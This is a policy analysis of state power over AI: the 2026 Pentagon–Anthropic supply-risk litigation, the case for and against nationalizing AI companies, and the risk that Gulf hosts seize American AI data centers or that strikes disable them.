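The Pentagon defended the designation with a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Michael also said Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later said company leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them for permission for an exception to a limit. In court, the government largely abandoned the claim about remote access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other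 AI models whose workings are hard to inspect, but it still argued that it could not trust the company.

Two courts then reached different results, because the Pentagon had used two different laws:

| Date in 2026 | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Blocks the measures while the case continues | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the second designation |
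| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the exclusion, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential only days before he declared it a danger, and that Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close". Anthropic lost on its separation-of-powers claim, perhaps the closest of its claims to the argument that won in *Youngstown*. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that she had given too little weight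 to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

The case in Washington concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. In April the judges declined to interfere, weighing the risk of doing so during an active military conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, two of them suggested that AI's unpredictability and the lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough reason to exclude the company (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In September those two formed the majority and found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).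 Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November. The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude under the 2018 law. The California ruling rejects only the wider attempt to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from contractors' unrelated business. Meanwhile, other parts of the government had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

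The dispute was about a contract, and the government seized nothing. But the Pentagon treated a kill switch that Anthropic didn't have as a reason to expel the company. It would presumably object more strongly to a real one in an American data center, particularly if foreign governments held the keys.

### For and against nationalizing AI

A government can gain control of AI companies without owning them outright. It can buy most of their output, take a minority stake (as the US government did with Intel in 2025), or direct a joint project that the companies staff. Full nationalization would give the state control of the weights, chips and decisions. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made the government the only owner of fissile material until 1964.

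The security argument for government control is the most developed. Aschenbrenner thinks private companies cannot protect their weights from foreign spies, and that the government will not let startups control a technology that could decide wars. He expects a joint national project rather than simple confiscation. A single project could also slow down for safety without losing to a domestic competitor, though it might race harder against China.

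Others object to letting companies decide how a country fights, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth made much the same point about "unelected tech executives". The objection is fair, but it is weaker if the officials in charge work in secret or if the system they control helps them stay in office.

That possibility is the main argument against nationalization. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's paper for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), tentatively concluded that merging Western AGI projects would be a mistake, largely because it would concentrate power. With several companies, a president who wants an AI system for an illegal purpose may have to persuade several sets of managers, and the public may hear about it when one refuses. The Anthropic dispute gives this argument some support, since the company could refuse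 the Pentagon and Americans learned what the Pentagon wanted. But other suppliers were still willing to work with the Pentagon after the refusal.

How competently the government would develop AI is harder to judge. It built the atomic bomb quickly, but with contractors, and it had no existing commercial industry to disrupt. Nationalizing AI companies might drive away researchers who joined to work for a private firm or who hold valuable shares. If model weights are about to become a decisive weapon, better security may be worth a large loss of efficiency. If AI spreads more gradually, the government could probably get most of that security through rules and contracts, while leaving more people able to object.

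### Who could resist an unlawful takeover

If a president seized the leading AI companies without legal authority, the courts could act within weeks. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 27 days after Trump announced them, although she suspended her order for a week so the government could appeal (Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026)). Her final ruling took six months, which is about how far the best closed models are ahead of free ones in hacking.

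A court would also have trouble undoing the seizure. Truman could return a steel mill intact, but a government could return a data center and keep a copy of the weights. If a judge ordered it to delete the copy, the company would have no good way to check. The most useful ruling would come before the copying, as when the Supreme Court froze steelworkers' wages in 1952 while it considered the case, but a government that moved quickly would have finished by then. Judges also hesitate to intervene in wartime, and a takeover would most likely come during a war or what the president described as one.

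Staff may be able to do more than judges in the first days of a seizure. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board fired Sam Altman, and he was back within five days. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, although signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

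Employees who refused to work could delay the next model, but they might not stop the government from using the current one. The Pentagon was already running Claude without Anthropic's help. The technicians who keep the cooling and power on mostly work for cloud companies and may not know or care what the machines are doing. Refusal also becomes less effective as models take over more of the research. Researchers could do more by refusing to hand over the weights, or by erasing copies before soldiers reached them, but they would risk prison if a court later found the takeover lawful.

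Investors can sue for compensation, but they may not get it. In 2008 the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A major shareholder sued, and in 2015 a judge ruled that the government had acted illegally but awarded no damages, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later threw out the claim. Shareholders in a profitable AI company would have a stronger case, but they could still win only money. Amazon and Google would have more leverage than other investors because they own the data centers and employ the technicians, but they also depend on federal contracts and permits. The investors who filed a brief supporting Anthropic were mostly foundations and social-investment firms.

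Foreign partners would have the least influence over custody. Any keys they held could help only as far as the locks worked, and data centers on their soil only as far as the machines there were useful. American companies may operate about half of the compute outside the United States and China, so an ally that wanted to keep its share running after the U.S. government took over might first have to seize those data centers from their operators.

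## American AI campuses in the Gulf

American companies are helping to build two very large AI campuses in the Persian Gulf, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. In both countries a company close to the ruling family has custody of the site, while the US government relies on export rules, contracts and American staff to control how the chips are used. Neither country has tried to seize anything. So far only Iran, whose drones hit Amazon's sites in March 2026, has put Gulf data centers out of action.

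### The two projects

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 for the launch of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives the leading role to G42, an Emirati AI company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will cost about $30 billion. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

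The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In mid-November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still gave the end of the year as the expected date. Two hundred megawatts can power about 100,000 current chips, as many as in the seized cluster in the earlier example.

Saudi Arabia's project belongs to Humain, a company that the kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up in 2025. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the state oil company, Aramco, owns 49% of Humain. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts and says it is on schedule despite the war with Iran, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

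Its current projects are much smaller. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that construction has begun on the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast. In October Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of new Nvidia systems, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts this at about 27,000 chips, with the first due in late 2026.

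In November a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies reports that up to $293 million is for chips drawing about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million is for grid connections that could eventually supply a gigawatt. At the ratio of power to chips in Humain's Nvidia deal, 25 megawatts would run about 8,000 chips.

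| | Stargate UAE | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Planned power | 1 GW, on a 5 GW campus | More than 6 GW |
| Next stage | 200 MW, due in 2026 | 84 MW of Nvidia systems from late 2026; 100 MW under construction |
| Builder | G42 | Humain, with DataVolt at the Red Sea site |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Humain |
| First large US chip approval (November 2025) | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or equivalent, for G42 | The same, for Humain |

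Chip approvals are easier to count than deliveries. Microsoft, which has its own data centers in the UAE, said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there and licenses for 60,400 more. G42's first approval would have filled only about a third of Stargate UAE's first stage.

It is also unclear who will own the chips in Stargate UAE. American rules let G42, OpenAI and Oracle each receive them, so any of the three could be the owner. If G42 owns them, the American companies would own neither the chips they run nor the building that houses them. Ownership is clearer for Humain, which is buying chips and renting out their use. Its first customer at the Red Sea campus is Nebius, a Dutch cloud company (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)).

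### If the host ordered the operator out

Suppose Abu Dhabi told OpenAI and Oracle to leave Stargate UAE within 48 hours. Washington's first response would probably be to stop exports.

In July 2026 the US Commerce Department let certain organizations in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without a license. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists government agencies (including the armed forces), G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies. Other state-owned corporations still need a license. The approval for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless Commerce extends it. The two companies were expected to become American by then and must apply again if they don't.

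This approval covers shipments, so although it resembles an expiring license, the chips G42 had already installed would run as before on 7 April 2027. Making G42 an American company would give the US government more legal power over it, but its buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi.

The rule also normally requires a license to transfer chips from one user to another inside the UAE, but ministries and the armed forces are approved recipients. On a plain reading, a ministry that took the chips from Oracle might not break this requirement until Commerce removed the ministry from the approved list. Commerce could do that quickly and stop all further shipments, but it couldn't shut down the chips already in the building.

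Saudi Arabia has no comparable exemption, so Washington can decide on Humain's shipments case by case. That gives it more control over new shipments, but it has just as little control over hardware already delivered.

The security conditions depend on people being present. The Commerce Department attached security and reporting requirements to the November 2025 approvals, and its export control officer in the UAE works with local authorities to monitor sensitive goods. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China. If the host closed the site, the reports would stop and the officer could not get in. The US government would realize at once that something was wrong, but could no longer tell where the chips were or who was using them.

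With 48 hours' warning, the American operators could erase the model weights, delete their software and cancel passwords. If soldiers arrived unannounced, the operators might manage none of this. After a seizure, the host country would have the chips, the building and the power supply, but it would need technicians. The UAE has more of them than most host countries would. Core42 already runs a cloud business, and G42's researchers have trained language models in Arabic. Their staff would still have to learn to run an unfamiliar site without Nvidia's help.

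Humain runs its own sites in Saudi Arabia, so there would be no American operator to expel from them. The American companies there are mostly suppliers and customers, and Humain could cut off a customer by closing its account. Amazon is an exception, with a Saudi cloud region that was due to open in 2026 (Combs 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*).

Both hosts also control the electricity. At full size, the UAE campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). In a shortage, the government might cut the campus's supply just to keep homes air-conditioned, without intending to seize the chips.

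### Chinese customers

Chinese companies can rent AI chips in other countries instead of importing them. The United States restricted this on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a license to ship advanced AI chips anywhere if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also covers some other countries under American arms embargoes.

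The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000, and roughly 750 H100s reach the threshold. Stargate UAE's first stage would exceed the threshold if Chinese companies used even 1% of its chips. An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among several linked data centers, because the rule counts them together.

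The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data center imports chips for local customers and then transfers them to a Chinese company's service above the threshold, the transfer needs a license, even if the current holder had no part in the original purchase. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

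That threat would worry a host that wanted more American chips, but a host that had expelled the American operators would probably have lost its supply already. It would then have little more to lose by renting the machines to Chinese AI companies, which are short of chips and would be obvious customers. Iran could not find buyers for its oil in 1951, but a Gulf government might find customers for a seized data center within a week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as closing a loophole in existing export restrictions. The rule may well do that, but it can't stop a government that has seized a data center from sharing it.

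### Digital embassies

Gulf governments also want to host other countries' data, and those countries may not want Gulf courts or police to access it. One answer is a digital embassy (or data embassy), a data center in one country where another country's law applies to the data.

Estonia and Luxembourg made the first such agreement in 2017. Estonia stores copies of important government records in a Luxembourg data center, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part without permission. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies make similar arrangements on a much larger scale. Under one arrangement, a foreign government would have a data center to itself. Under another, a cloud company in Saudi Arabia would store its customers' data under the law of a foreign country that the Saudi government had approved.

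Without one of these agreements, a local judge could order a data center to hand over a foreign customer's files. But if the host country orders the operator out, the agreement gives the foreign state only a legal complaint. Real embassies have the same weakness. Within weeks of the hostage-taking in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the American diplomats, but Iran held most of them until January 1981.

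Estonia's arrangement does protect its records if an invader seizes the computers in Tallinn, because the government would still have copies in Luxembourg. Records are easy to copy and useful wherever they are, but a country that rents 10,000 chips in Riyadh has no second set elsewhere unless it pays for one.

### Would a Gulf host do it?

The UAE can already get a lot of compute legally. Its ministries and armed forces need no license for American chips, and Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. In the earlier calculation, a host that received more than about 22% of a site's benefits did better by cooperating. A fifth of the chips plus rent, jobs and local AI services probably puts the UAE above that threshold. Seized chips also lose value quickly, so a host that wants to matter in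 AI needs continued shipments more than the chips it already has.

The UAE also depends on the United States for its defense. American troops are based at Al Dhafra, outside Abu Dhabi, and the UAE bought its most advanced missile defenses from American companies. Having just come under fire from Iran, the UAE government has a strong reason not to antagonize the country that supplies its interceptors.

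Emirati money in the United States would be at risk too. The Commerce Department values the UAE's direct investment there at over $1 trillion, more than 30 times the cost of Stargate UAE. The figure seems to include money the UAE has only promised, but even a small part of it would exceed that cost. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, so Gulf rulers can't assume that Washington wouldn't freeze their money. Some of the Emirati money is also supposed to fund Stargate's data centers in America, so each country would hold compute that the other had helped pay for.

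However, the host may gain bargaining power once the buildings are finished, as Vernon described. Only a few people would have to agree to a seizure. The man who controls G42 is also the UAE's national security adviser, and no independent court or opposition party could do much to stop him. A ruler who, like Aschenbrenner, expected AI to determine who has military power might also accept losses far greater than the value of the chips.

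The US might also punish a seizure less severely than the size of these investments suggests, because it depends on the Gulf states too. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. The US military wants to keep its base. The Commerce Department has also said it will look favorably on chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the favorable treatment and called for the commerce secretary to testify about it.

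A Gulf government would probably not take over a whole campus while relations were good. It could instead ask for a larger share of the chips, priority for its ministries, or a quiet exception for a Chinese customer. An American operator with $30 billion of equipment in the country and an investor to please might well agree, as several oil companies did in Venezuela.

The risk of seizure would be greater if the US government first cut off the UAE's access to American AI. In June 2026 it made Anthropic suspend all foreigners' access to two models. If it ordered OpenAI to stop serving the UAE from chips in the UAE, the UAE would already be losing the benefits of cooperation and would no longer have most of its reasons not to seize the site.

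### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Early on 1 March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE. Another came down near one of the company's sites in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards later said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

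Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centers separate enough that one group can keep working if another fails. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Morocco World News. They started a fire at one site, where crews shut off both the outside power and the generators. Water used to fight the fire did further damage. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that businesses, banks and government bodies lost services.

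*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later Amazon could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline with damage in several zones. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon was replacing the equipment and gave no date for restoring service.

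Amazon still had its legal title, its passwords and its staff, and the UAE and Bahrain still had soldiers and police around the buildings, but none of this helped. Without sending anyone inside, Iran could stop everyone else from using the machines, though it could not use them itself. An agreement between owner and host doesn't bind a third country that wants the site destroyed, and a lock on the chips wouldn't deter it.

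In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The site is near the Al Dhafra base. According to the Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, the first stage will stay where it is, with some added protection from air attack. The rest will probably be spread around the country rather than built on one campus. Officials are considering underground buildings, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, and the country's own interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details.

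These measures make sense against Iran, but they would also help the UAE keep a site it had seized from its owner. The United States would find it much harder to disable a data center that was inside a mountain and had its own air defenses and backup power. Spreading the chips over many sites would also give the American operators more entrances to monitor.

### Which work to send abroad

The safest thing to keep in a foreign data center is an encrypted copy of the weights, with the key stored somewhere else. If a drone destroys the building, the owner loses only one of several copies. But storing a copy takes only a few disks, so it doesn't justify building a gigawatt data center.

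Serving customers takes far more chips, and it exposes readable weights to the host, which could copy them in a seizure or secretly steal them beforehand. An operator can limit the damage by choosing which model to serve. If anyone can already download the model, the host gains no weights by seizing the building. Losing an older private model would do less harm than losing the newest one. The choice of model doesn't protect customers' questions and files, which may still be on the machines.

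American export rules no longer determine whether companies run their best models in Abu Dhabi, though other conditions may still apply at particular sites. The November rule formally removed the special export category for model weights, which the Trump administration had already said in 2025 it would not enforce.

Training a new model is the riskiest work to do abroad because it exposes the newest weights for weeks or months, along with the training software and often the data. If the host country seizes the site during training, it gets the unfinished model and the machines to finish it.

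Training progress is easy to preserve. Engineers regularly store a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to restart. For a model with a trillion parameters, this might be 14 terabytes, which would take about 19 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit link. An owner that sent a checkpoint home every few hours would lose less than a day's progress in a seizure or a drone strike. The owner would still need another cluster large enough to continue training, and those are usually busy. After a seizure, the host would also have almost the same checkpoint.

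| Work at the foreign site | What a seizer could get besides the chips | What the owner loses if the site goes dark |
|---|---|---|
| Storing encrypted weights, with the key elsewhere | Nothing readable | One copy |
| Serving a freely downloadable model | Customers' data | Capacity |
| Serving the newest private model | Customers' data and the model | Capacity |
| Training a new model | The unfinished model and the methods behind it | Hours of work, then a wait for another large cluster |

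Serving a freely downloadable or older model therefore looks like the best use of a large site in the Gulf. It brings in money, and if the site fails, the owner can send customers' questions to another country within seconds, as long as it has spare chips there. Amazon's customers could move because Amazon had room in other regions. A company that came to rely on the whole 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi would have nowhere to move its customers, because no one keeps that many AI chips idle in case of war, and the largest AI data center in the world in November 2026 had a capacity of about 1 gigawatt.
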